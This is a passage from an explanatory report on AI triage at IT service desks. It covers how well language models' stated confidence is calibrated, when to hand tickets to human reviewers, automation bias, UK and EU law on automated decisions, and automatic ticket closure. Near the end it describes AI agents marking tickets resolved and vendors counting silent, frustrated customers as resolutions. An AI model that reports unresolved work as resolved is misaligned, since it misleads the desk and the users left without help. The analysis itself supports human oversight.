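If the ratings are consistently wrong, the desk can correct them by fitting a curve that converts each raw score into the rate people found. In the example, the curve would change 0.1% to 0.3%. It cannot separate tickets that share a score, and it may not work for other kinds of ticket. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested a labelling model's calibrated scores on a range of tasks. When the researchers kept only labels with at least 90% confidence, the median task retained 37.6% of its items, and only 81.5% of those labels were correct.

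### What a language model's stated confidence is worth

Many triage systems get a confidence score by prompting a language model to state one. This works with any model, including commercial ones whose internal probabilities the customer cannot see, but the scores tend to be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models and found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%.

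The models were most overconfident on hard questions. In one task, they were given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and they guessed the age at which the person would die and stated the chance that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within one year, they stated a 34.2% chance on average, but the true chance was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they were underconfident, stating 80.5% on average when the true chance was 92.0%. If the same pattern holds for tickets, stated confidence will be least reliable on the deceptive ones, where the desk needs it most.

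Training can help a model report its confidence accurately, but only up to a point. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three small reasoning models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. They then trained one of the models with rewards for accurate confidence. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Results were better when they trained the model on examples covering the whole range of confidence before using the rewards.

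Stated confidence is also too coarse for a threshold of 0.125%. In the life expectancy task, 91.4% of chat models' answers and 61.1% of reasoning models' answers were multiples of 5%. A model that rounds this way cannot distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 2%. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) reports that stated confidence nevertheless ranks cases surprisingly well. Internal probabilities give finer scores where they are available. Asking the model several times gives the finest scores, but it costs more and made some strong models perform worse.

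A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six models the same answers, either as the model's own or as a user's. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when the answers were presented as the model's own, depending on the measure. A triage system could therefore present the model's proposed category as a colleague's suggestion before asking for a confidence score. The experiment used multiple-choice exam questions, so a service desk would have to check that this works on tickets.

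Brier scores vary widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103, and the one person who took the test scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time. The worst, at 0.367, was one of the newer models. The paper concludes that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, but the top two models' scores are equal to three decimals, and the Brier score partly measures accuracy as well as calibration.

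A desk should not choose its model by calibration alone. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025), where models selected studies for literature reviews, those that found nearly all the relevant studies were often among the worst calibrated. Such a model could still suit a desk that cares most about recall. To use a model's stated score, the desk should sort old labelled tickets by it, count the sensitive and routine tickets above each possible cut-off, and compare the consequences as in the example of the two settings. This method works even with a poorly calibrated score, as long as the score puts tickets in a useful order.

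### The theory: Chow's rule and learning to defer

The handover rule is a version of one that Chow worked out in 1970 for when a classifier should refuse to answer. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and c for a refusal. If the classifier's best answer has probability q of being correct, the average penalty for answering is 1 − q, so it should refuse when q is below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the case of two classes with c = 0.2. The classifier answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80% and "no" when it is below 20%, and refuses in between.

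A review costs the desk £2 and saves an expected £1,600 on a sensitive ticket, so c = 2 / 1,600 = 0.00125. The handover threshold is Chow's lower limit for this value of c. The desk does not need the upper limit, because a ticket that is certainly sensitive also goes to a person.

Chow's rule assumes that the classifier knows the true probabilities. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) therefore consider it unsuitable when the scores are estimated from data. They prefer to choose the threshold by measuring recall and the false alarm rate at each setting, which is essentially how the example desk compared its two settings. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites researchers who found that Chow's rule performed poorly with badly estimated probabilities and who proposed separate thresholds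 for different classes. Separate thresholds also make sense on a service desk because missing an impostor and providing a screen reader late do different amounts of harm.

Chow's rule also treats a refusal as having a fixed price, however well the person then decides. Research on "learning to defer" drops this assumption. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives the cost of passing a case to an expert as

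c = α × (1 if the expert is wrong, otherwise 0) + β

If α is C_miss and β is C_review, a sensitive ticket costs C_review + (1 − r) × C_miss on average, as in the handover rule. The formula also includes the cost of a reviewer mistaking a routine ticket for a sensitive one, which the handover rule omits. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) provides a way to train the classifier and the decision to defer together.

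This lets the system learn where human review helps. Reviewers might recognise 95% of health-related tickets but only 30% of impostors, because a fluent impostor fools people too. At the same costs, the threshold for handing a ticket to a person would be about 0.11% for health and 0.33% for impostors. If reviewers recognised so few impostors, the desk would need a better identity check more than it needed more reviews.

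Such systems need more data than most desks have. Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, criticise earlier methods for needing a human decision on every training case and for ignoring that some errors cost more than others and that reviewers' time is limited. Their method needs only one expert's decision per case and keeps within each reviewer's capacity. It cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average in fraud detection tests, but the analysts were simulated. A desk with 100 sensitive tickets a month in seven classes would have only about 14 per class to learn from each month.

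The simple rule also changes when review time is limited. If the desk has time for only 585 reviews, it should review the tickets with the largest p × r × C_miss, even if that leaves many others above the threshold unreviewed.

The data also has a gap that more tickets would not fill. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that a bank that declines a purchase never learns whether it was fraudulent. A service desk, like TickIt's developers, has the opposite problem because it knows least about the tickets the model did not flag. A system trained only on reviewed tickets would have the same blind spots as the filter that selected them.

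### A new kind of ticket

Suppose the company introduces an AI assistant that records meetings and emails summaries to participants. A week later, an employee writes, "The meeting assistant keeps sending me summaries of calls I wasn't in. Can you turn these emails off?" One of the calls was about redundancies. The employee has reported a personal data breach but is only annoyed by the emails.

The model's data include thousands of requests to turn off notifications, nearly all harmless, so it puts the probability that this one reports a breach at 0.05%. By the handover rule, a review would prevent 0.0005 × 0.8 × £2,000 = £0.80 of harm, less than its £2 cost, so the model switches off the emails and the assistant keeps sending summaries to the wrong people. If one in five such tickets reports a breach, the model's estimate of p was 400 times too low, and a review would have prevented £320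 of harm.

Good calibration on last month's tickets would not have prevented this, since none of them concerned the assistant. Asking several models might not help either, because the same familiar wording could mislead them all. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases from cases unlike anything in the training data. A classifier that has learned only the boundaries between categories can detect ambiguity but can't measure how unusual a ticket is, so the desk would need a separate check for that.

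Language models are better at noticing unfamiliar requests. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) found that a Claude model recognised 85.6% of requests that fitted none of the known categories, compared with 58.1% for a smaller model trained for the task. Claude still missed about one in seven, and the meeting assistant ticket is harder still because it fits a known category. A check that measures the ticket's similarity to old ones would probably find many close matches.

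The desk knows that the assistant is new, which is not in the model's training data. A fixed rule can send every ticket about a newly introduced system to a person for the first three months. If there are 60 such tickets a month, reviewing them takes three hours, and the decisions give the desk labelled examples for estimating p later.

This does not help when an attacker uses a new story to target an old system. An impostor with a new excuse for a password reset will sound much like the thousands of employees who really forgot their passwords, and the model has judged nearly all of those employees' requests correctly. The fixed identity check for resets therefore has to apply no matter how low the model rates the risk.

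## What makes human review effective

Handing a ticket to a person prevents harm only if that person notices the problem and can still change the outcome. The handover calculation assumed that reviewers recognise 80% of the sensitive tickets they see. Experiments in medicine and data checking suggest that the real share could be much lower when the model suggests a wrong answer, and that it depends partly on how the desk sets up the review.

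### What counts as a review gate

A review gate holds a ticket until a person has decided on it. Companies use "human in the loop" to describe both review gates and weaker arrangements. The table shows how each arrangement would handle this message from an impostor: "New phone. Please send my login code to this number."

| Arrangement | What happens to the impostor's request |
|---|---|
| Notification | The model sends the code and a technician gets a message about it |
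| Approval click | A technician presses "approve" without checking, because the model proposed it |
| Appeal | The model sends the code, and the real owner complains after losing the account |
| Audit | The model sends the code, and someone finds the error in a sample a month later |
| Review gate | The code stays put until a person has checked who is asking |

In ServiceNow's copilot mode, a person approves each solution, but this is a real check only if that person examines the solution first. It is hard to tell whether approvals involve real review, because the software can be identical either way.

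British employers have the same problem in recruitment. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought their automated tools only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and picked candidates by hand. In its case study, a manager is trained to review every score, but looks closely at candidates marked green and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as fully automated, even though a person makes the final click. Service desk reviewers may fall into the same habit if they are shown a coloured risk score.

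### One gate in detail

Suppose the desk sets up a gate for possible misconduct complaints, such as Elena's about Mark. Once the conflict-of-interest rule has excluded any reviewer whom the ticket concerns, the review has four steps:

1. The reviewer reads Elena's own words and a list of the people who can read the intended queue. The screen does not yet show the model's category, score or proposal.
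2. The reviewer records how likely the ticket is to be sensitive, from 0 to 100%.
3. The screen shows the model's rating, its proposed queue and the sentence in the ticket that prompted the flag.
4. The reviewer decides.

Reviewers need more choices than "approve" and "reject". They should also be able to pick another queue, stop a requested action, call in a specialist or ask the reporter a question. A reviewer couldn't tell from reading alone whether Daniel has resigned or is about to lose his job, but could find out by phoning the department head.

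The three minutes per review in the earlier calculations is a planning average, so the software shouldn't enforce it as a limit. The desk does need a deadline for the first reading, such as one working hour for this class. The record should hold the ticket number, the reviewer, the times, both ratings, the final decision and a reason chosen from a short list, but it doesn't need another copy of Elena's text.

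If nobody opens the ticket within the hour, it stays restricted and an alarm goes to a deputy, then to the manager on duty. The ticket should never pass the gate just because time ran out. Holding a ticket can also do harm, so for a request with a fixed date, such as the removal of Daniel's access, the alarm has to be timed by counting back from that date.

### The argument for review, premise by premise

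The case for a gate rests on five premises:

1. The tickets that need a person reach the reviewer.
2. The reviewer sees enough to judge them.
3. The reviewer has the time to judge and the authority to overrule the model.
4. Reviewers correct more errors than they add.
5. Their decisions take effect before the harm does.

Review makes triage safer if all five conditions hold. Each usually holds only in part, and the losses accumulate. On the example desk, the filter sends 90 of 100 sensitive tickets to reviewers, who recognise 72 of them as sensitive. If one in twenty of those decisions comes too late, the desk protects about 68 tickets. Better reviewers would not protect the 10 tickets that the filter missed, because reviewers never see them.

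Reviewers can miss errors even when the information they need is on the screen. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had in fact chosen the figures, including the errors. Every screen showed the original table, the suggested figure and, at the bottom, the rules for what counts. Participants caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but 31% of those they could identify as wrong only by applying the rules.

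A service desk reviewer will probably notice a wrong name. A ticket from an employee who wants to stop the meeting assistant's emails is harder to judge, because the reviewer has to know that sending summaries to the wrong people is a data breach. Training in data protection would help more with that ticket than a better screen.

The third premise concerns authority as well as time. Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it. Those with the extra work rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. That trade-off would be a bad one at a gate where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. If the desk asks reviewers for a reason when they overrule the model, it should also ask for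 one when they agree with it.

The fifth premise fails when the software acts before the person does, for example by emailing Elena's complaint to Mark's team. AI agents make this harder to avoid because they take several steps per ticket. An agent might look up an account, reset its password and write to the reporter. A reviewer who approves only the message has no control over the reset. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO now expects companies to assess the whole chain of steps, since human input at one point may not be meaningful.

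### What reviewers do with a wrong suggestion

The fourth premise has the most evidence against it. Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's suggestions, leads people to accept wrong advice and to overlook problems the machine did not flag.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and in 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The wrong suggestions did less harm than these gaps suggest, because part of each gap comes from correct suggestions improving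 accuracy.

The source of the advice may matter less than its quality. In an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues, described in the same paper, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. A desk would therefore gain little by having a junior technician pass on the model's proposal as a colleague's view.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder result. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. They did better overall with the AI, but in about 7% of the assisted judgements, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice. An answer counted as right if it was on the correct side of a 25% threshold that matters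 for a DNA test.

The 7% looks small compared with the radiologists' figures mainly because it is calculated over all assisted judgements, including those where the AI was right. All participants worked alone first and then with the AI, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

These switches were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied more on the AI. Experts with more experience, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on it less.

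Beck and colleagues found that review can also help a great deal. They scored each participant on seven suggestions, four of which were wrong. Accepting every suggestion would have given an accuracy of 43%, and participants reached 66% to 68%. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it cannot show whether people would have done better alone. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did.

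That gain depended on how often the suggestions were wrong. Let e be the share of the model's decisions that are wrong, f the share of those that reviewers correct, and b the share of right decisions that they spoil. Review raises accuracy when

e × f > (1 − e) × b

Suppose reviewers correct two-thirds of the model's wrong decisions and wrongly change a tenth of its right ones. If the model is wrong 57% of the time, as in the experiment, they correct 38 decisions in every 100 and wrongly change about 4. If it is wrong 5% of the time, they correct about 3 and wrongly change 9 or 10, so their review would make the results worse.

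This count weights all errors equally. A miss usually does far more harm than a false alarm, so a gate can be worthwhile even if its reviewers add more errors than they remove.

Overall accuracy can also hide a change in how reviewers judge. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment that gave 290 people different kinds of AI help or none, uses two measures to separate ability from caution. H is the share of real cases that a person flags, F is the share of harmless ones, and Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve:

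sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Sensitivity is the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart, and a higher criterion means more reluctance to flag. Reviewers who recognise 80% of the sensitive tickets at the example gate and wrongly keep 10% of the routine ones have a sensitivity of 2.12 and a criterion of 0.22. They decide 88% of the 585 tickets correctly. If the screen began to show reassuring notes from the model, and their criterion rose to 0.7 while their sensitivity stayed the same, they would recognise only 64% of the sensitive tickets, or about 58 instead of 72. A manager who watched only accuracy would still see an improvement, to 91%, because most tickets at the gate are routine.

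It is uncertain how far these experiments apply to service desks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result. Reviewing a misconduct complaint is very different from reading a mammogram, and a reviewer who knows the people involved may be more willing to disagree with a model.

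### Judging before or after seeing the model's answer

Hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has judged the ticket is one of the best-supported changes a desk could make. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), reviewing earlier research, reports that people rely less on an AI's mistakes if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. Explanations are less dependable. They can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This favours showing the reviewer the sentence that prompted a flag, which is quick to check, over a paragraph of the model's reasoning.

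*Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested the order of information more directly. Participants estimated quantities after reading some background, and saw a misleading number (an anchor) before or after the background. The researchers divided each estimate's distance from the anchor by the true value's distance from the anchor, so a result near 0 means the estimate was close to the anchor. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came last. The anchor did not come from an AI, and the paper's stated effect size does not match its own averages, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The result suggests showing reviewers the ticket first and the score last, even if they record nothing in between.

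Recording the first judgement has a further use, because it lets the desk measure how far its reviewers follow the model. Researchers call this the weight of advice:

weight = (final rating − first rating) / (model's rating − first rating)

If a reviewer first rates Elena's ticket 60% likely to be sensitive, the model rates it 5%, and the reviewer settles on 25%, the weight is (25 − 60) / (5 − 60), or 0.64. The reviewer moved almost two-thirds of the way towards the model's rating. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which family doctors moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk. In their own experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did. Following good advice is sensible, so the desk should look at the weight separately for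 tickets on which the model turned out to be wrong.

If the extra step adds 20 seconds to each of the 585 monthly reviews, it takes just over three hours and costs £130 a month. At £2,000 a miss, it pays for itself if it prevents one miss every 15 months.

Having reviewers answer before they see the model's answer will not remove the model's influence altogether, since they know that something flagged the ticket for review. They can also stick to their first answer when the model's is better. If a reviewer wants to release a ticket that the model rates as very likely to be sensitive, a second person should decide.

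### When an outage fills the gate

A well-designed gate can still fail if too many tickets arrive at once. Suppose the company's login service breaks down on a Monday morning. By noon, 2,000 employees have written that they are locked out of their accounts, and the filter flags every message as a possible account takeover. The gate has one reviewer, who works eight hours a day and handles 20 tickets an hour, so these tickets alone need 100 hours of review. The gate also receives about 28 ordinary tickets each working day, so the backlog would last about three weeks.

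That afternoon, another employee reports typing a password into a strange page. Suppose also that four of the 2,000 lockouts are real takeovers by an intruder exploiting the confusion. The desk has three options.

| | Let everything through | Hold everything | Separate lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage tickets that a person reviews | 0 | 2,000 | 60 |
| Real takeovers among them | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
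| Review time for outage tickets | None | 100 hours | 3 hours |
| Password report | Passes without review | Waits about 12 working days | A person reads it the same day |

Letting everything through when the review queue is overloaded keeps the service desk moving, but it removes the protection that review provides. An attacker who learned of the policy could overload the queue on purpose to avoid review.

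The handover rule counts only the cost of reviewers' time, not the effects of delay. By that rule, holding everything looks worthwhile, because the reviews cost £4,000 and prevent £6,400 of harm if reviewers recognise 80% of takeovers. But it also keeps 2,000 people waiting for an answer and leaves a password report in the queue long after an intruder could have used the password.

The separate lane takes tickets with a feature that the outage does not explain, such as a powerful account, a login from an unfamiliar country or a lockout that began on Sunday. In the example, it catches three of the four takeovers. The fourth is among the other 1,940 tickets, a rate of 0.05%, which is below the review threshold of 0.125%. The desk links these tickets to the outage and keeps them open until the service returns. A reviewer then checks the tickets of people who still cannot log in, and will probably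 find the fourth takeover unless the intruder left the password unchanged.

The desk should write the lane's criteria before it needs them. Ndichu and colleagues report that security analysts under a constant stream of alerts resort to blanket suppression rules, skim by severity and trust their tools' scores too much. A service desk could detect the same drift with two measures they define: the share of items nobody has decided on, and the drop in a reviewer's accuracy from the start of a shift to a later hour.

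### The case against gates

Gates slow the desk down even on ordinary days, and the delay grows sharply as reviewers get busier. If tickets arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before one reviewer opens a ticket. With λ arrivals an hour and a capacity of μ:

wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

At a review capacity of 20 tickets an hour, the wait is 3 minutes when 10 tickets arrive an hour, 27 minutes when 18 arrive and 57 minutes when 19 arrive. Spare capacity keeps the wait short, though a manager who sees a reviewer idle for half the day may want to fill that time. A quick gate therefore needs more reviewer time than the 29 hours a month in the earlier example.

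For some tickets, delay is the main danger. When an employee reports typing a password into a suspicious page, it is better to end that account's open sessions immediately and have a person review the decision afterwards, because the employee can log in again. A message about a threat to someone's safety should go straight to the person who will respond, without a separate reviewer.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. Only the person who installs Ruth's screen reader needs to see her request. Human review adds a second person, and Ruth chose neither of them. If five reviewers take turns, all five may be able to open her ticket, so the review may expose the sensitive information it is supposed to protect.

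The best remedy is to have the person who will handle a ticket also review it. The few people who install assistive programs can review tickets with a health flag, and the person responsible for misconduct reports can review possible complaints. This is somewhat less flexible, since a general reviewer could cover for anyone on holiday. It also doesn't help with routine tickets that the filter flags by mistake, but those seldom contain much that a second reader could misuse.

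### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions where a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR broadly. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, 2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, when the effect on a person is significant, a company could not avoid Article 22 by having a technician click to approve whatever a model proposes. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, 2025), the Court added that people can demand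 an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data to reach the result.

*Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by Erskine-Fox, explains that Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK on 5 February 2026. Article 22 generally prohibited automated decisions, with narrow exceptions. The new articles mostly allow them if the company provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene.

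British law now also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Under the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer must consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the outcome. The reviewer must do this for every decision before the company applies it, so occasional spot checks are insufficient. The company should also record how the person was involved. The gate described above would meet these conditions, but a notification, an appeal or an audit would not. The guidance may still change, and a statutory code is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*.

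Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems on the Act's high-risk list and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

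### Does the law cover Ruth's ticket?

Article 22 and its British successors do not apply to most IT tickets. Routing the accountant's VPN fault has no significant effect on her, even if the model picks the wrong team and she loses a morning.

Ruth's request for a screen reader is harder to judge, because it depends on what the software does with the request. If a fixed rule sends every request for a listed assistive program to the people who install them, the software probably makes no decision in the legal sense. The ICO gives the example of a shop whose system accepts only certain payment cards. A person decided in advance which cards to accept, and the system applies that decision.

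If a model reads an employee's message and gives it a low priority, that is more likely to count as a decision, because the model evaluates information about her. A two-hour delay would hardly be significant. But if the low priority leaves her unable to work for a week, or the model refuses or closes the request, the effect on her employment could well be significant. The ICO lists employment and health among the areas to consider.

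In that case a lack of human review would be a serious problem, because the decision would rest partly on health data. The EU and the UK allow such automated decisions only under strict conditions, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law. Consent is a weak basis here, since an employee may not feel free to refuse her employer. The practical answer is to have a person decide requests like Ruth's.

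The ICO's advice on scale is that a company should apply the safeguards to everyone if it cannot reliably tell which people a decision significantly affects. A desk that lets a model refuse requests of every kind might therefore owe the accountant the same explanation and right to object as Ruth. A desk that keeps the model away from requests for assistive programs, dismissals and similar tickets has a better argument for treating the rest as ordinary.

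Article 14 of the AI Act probably does not cover ordinary triage, because sorting support tickets is not on the high-risk list. The list does include systems that allocate work based on people's behaviour or personal traits, and those that monitor and evaluate their performance. A support desk that uses AI to assign tickets based on how quickly each technician closed earlier ones may therefore be running a high-risk system. Article 14 would then protect the technicians, regardless of what the tickets contain.

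## Closing a ticket automatically and what goes wrong

A review gate can protect a ticket only while the ticket is open. Many service desks let software close a ticket when the reporter has not replied for a few days, and some now use an AI model to classify tickets as needing no more work. Both practices save time on ordinary faults, but they can close a sensitive ticket before anyone has dealt with it.

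### Five ways a request can end

Reports on automation often count very different outcomes as "resolved". The accountant's VPN fault could end in any of these ways:

| Outcome | What happens | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | An engineer corrects the timeout setting and asks her to try again | The connection still drops, but she can say so |
| Closed | The desk ends its work on the ticket | The fault returns, and she has to start again |
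| Dismissed | The desk closes the ticket without a repair because it does not support her home router | The router was not the cause |
| Merged as a duplicate | The desk attaches her ticket to a colleague's and works only on that one | The colleague had a different fault |
| Deflected | A chatbot offers her a help article, and she never submits a ticket | The article does not help, and the desk has no record of her problem |

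Deflection is the hardest outcome to check, because there is no ticket to reopen.

Automatic closure also relies on more assumptions when no person has handled the ticket. If an engineer has repaired the VPN, closing the ticket on a timer adds only the assumption that the accountant would have objected if the repair had failed. The engineer has also read the ticket and could have noticed anything unusual. If a model reads the ticket, sends an answer and closes it, the desk is also assuming that the model identified the problem correctly and that its answer worked.

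Two settings that look harmless separately can together let a ticket close without any person reading it. A manager may let an AI agent mark tickets as resolved because reporters can still object, and may let a timer close resolved tickets, assuming a technician has dealt with them. With both settings on, the timer can close a ticket that only the AI agent has judged resolved.

### What the software does by default

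In Jira Service Management, Atlassian's service desk product, the template for IT desks closes an incident three business days after a support agent resolves it. According to Atlassian's *Auto-close incidents after they are resolved*, a timer starts when the incident's resolution field is filled in and stops if an agent clears it. The timer would presumably run the same way if an AI agent had filled in the field. A desk can change the period or switch the timer off.

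A wait of three business days before closure would be too short for Ruth, who returns from sick leave on Monday, 2 November. If a technician installs her screen reader on Monday, 19 October, and marks the ticket resolved, the software closes it on Thursday, 22 October, eleven days before she can try the program.

ServiceNow lets administrators set how many days pass before an incident closes automatically, and whether to count from its resolution or its last update. The timer cannot close major incidents, according to ServiceNow's *Configure incidents to close automatically*. This exclusion is sensible, but it protects the tickets people are least likely to forget. Elena's mailbox complaint would rank far too low to be excluded.

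The same timer can also leave a misleading record. By default, when it runs, it records the logged-in administrator as the last person to update the ticket. Someone who later investigates the closure of Elena's complaint might conclude that this administrator decided to close it. The desk should give the timer its own name to record on the tickets it closes.

ServiceNow restricts closure by people more than closure by the timer. Ordinary support staff can resolve an incident, but ServiceNow's *Resolve and close an incident* reserves manual closure for administrators. A satisfied user can also close the incident. If neither does, the timer closes it without anyone deciding to.

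### The argument for automatic closure

Supporters of automatic closure argue that a reporter who doesn't reply is probably satisfied, that a dissatisfied one can easily reopen the ticket, and that old tickets left open make important ones harder to find.

How much silence reveals depends on who is silent. Let f be the share of tickets in a group that the desk really fixed, s₁ the share of reporters who stay silent after a real fix, and s₀ the share who stay silent although the problem remains. Then

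share fixed among silent reporters = f × s₁ / (f × s₁ + (1 − f) × s₀)

Suppose the desk fixes 90% of VPN faults. After a real fix, 80% of users stay silent, as do 20% of those whose connection keeps dropping. Of the silent users, 97% have a working VPN (0.72 / 0.74), so closing their tickets is reasonable.

Suppose an AI agent treats Elena's complaint as an email fault. It replies that messages can show as opened when another device is logged in, advises her to sign out everywhere, and marks the ticket resolved. Suppose also that this answer settles 30% of complaints like hers, because the cause was a forgotten tablet. Half of those people write back and half stay silent. The other 70% still suspect a colleague, and 90% of them are too afraid to reply. The silent reporters are then 78% of the total, made up of 15% whose problem is solved and 63% whose problem is not. Only 19% of silent reporters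 have a solved problem, so in this group silence suggests that something is still wrong.

Elena also has a practical reason not to answer the notice that her ticket will close. Mark administers the mailbox it arrives in and might read her reply. Other reporters may be unable to reply. An employee who is locked out of her account, for example, cannot email back to say that she still has the problem.

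Reopening a ticket is easy only if objections to closing it work. In the thread *Github issues going stale*, on a forum of the file-sharing project Nextcloud, a user describes replying twice to a warning that a bot would close two bug reports. The first reply kept them open, but the bot closed both after the second. This is one person's account, but Anthropic found a similar fault in its own scripts, described below.

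The claim about old tickets is the strongest of the three. A technician with 2,000 open tickets will struggle to find the 20 that matter today, and many of the rest may concern laptops the company no longer owns. But a desk can clear its working list without closing anything. It could move old tickets to a separate "waiting" list, tell the users who filed them that nobody is working on them, and have a person review the list once a quarter. The total number of open tickets would stay embarrassingly high, which is one reason managers may prefer closure.

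### How vendors count a resolution

Several companies that charge for AI agents by result count a customer's silence as a successful result. Intercom, which makes customer service software, charges $0.99 for each conversation that its agent, Fin, resolves. *Fin AI Agent outcomes* (Sher), Intercom's guide to these charges, distinguishes two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies with something like "that helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help.

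Intercom therefore counts a frustrated customer who leaves as an assumed resolution and charges for it. It does not charge if Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person, and it deducts the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. But it can charge for a customer who asked to speak to a person and then did not supply the information Fin requested.

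Other vendors use similar definitions. Fullview counts a resolution if the customer ignores its request for feedback and asks for no more help. SparrowDesk (2026) includes customers who leave without replying. Zendesk's rules, introduced in 2024, count an automatic reply to a sorted ticket as a resolution if neither the user nor a support agent publicly replies within 72 hours. This condition doesn't distinguish tickets whose users are satisfied from tickets that the whole desk has overlooked.

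Zendesk adds a check to its AI agents in which a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the request was resolved. The check can catch an answer that missed the question, but it cannot show whether, for example, a user's VPN stayed connected afterwards, because that information is not in the conversation.

Payment by result gives a vendor a reason to improve its agent, because it earns nothing for a failed attempt. But a closure can count as a result even when the reporter has given up. Suppose the hypothetical desk pays $0.99 for each of its 6,000 automatic closures a month, or $5,940, and 300 of those reporters had given up. The vendor earns $297 from their tickets and would have earned nothing by handing them to a person. Fini's *Resolution-based pricing*, a guide by another vendor, warns that silence alone is not evidence of a resolution. It describes stronger contracts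 that add a survey or a sampled review, and honest ones that refund the charge for reopened tickets. Intercom reports confirmed and assumed resolution rates separately, so its customers can at least see how much of the total is based on silence.

Staff targets create the same incentive even when no vendor is involved. A technician who must close 40 tickets a day has a reason to send Elena a standard answer, and a manager whose bonus depends on the number of open tickets has a reason to shorten the timer. But the most common request from users in the ITSM.tools survey was that the desk confirm a fix before closing the ticket.

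### Why a low reopening rate is weak evidence

Managers often defend automatic closure by pointing out that reporters reopen very few tickets. If people reopen only tickets that the desk closed wrongly, then

reopening rate = share of closures that are wrong × share of those that reporters reopen

If reporters object to 1% of closures, it could be that 2% were wrong and half of those reporters objected, or that 10% were wrong and one in ten objected. A low objection rate can therefore occur at a good desk or at one whose users have given up objecting.

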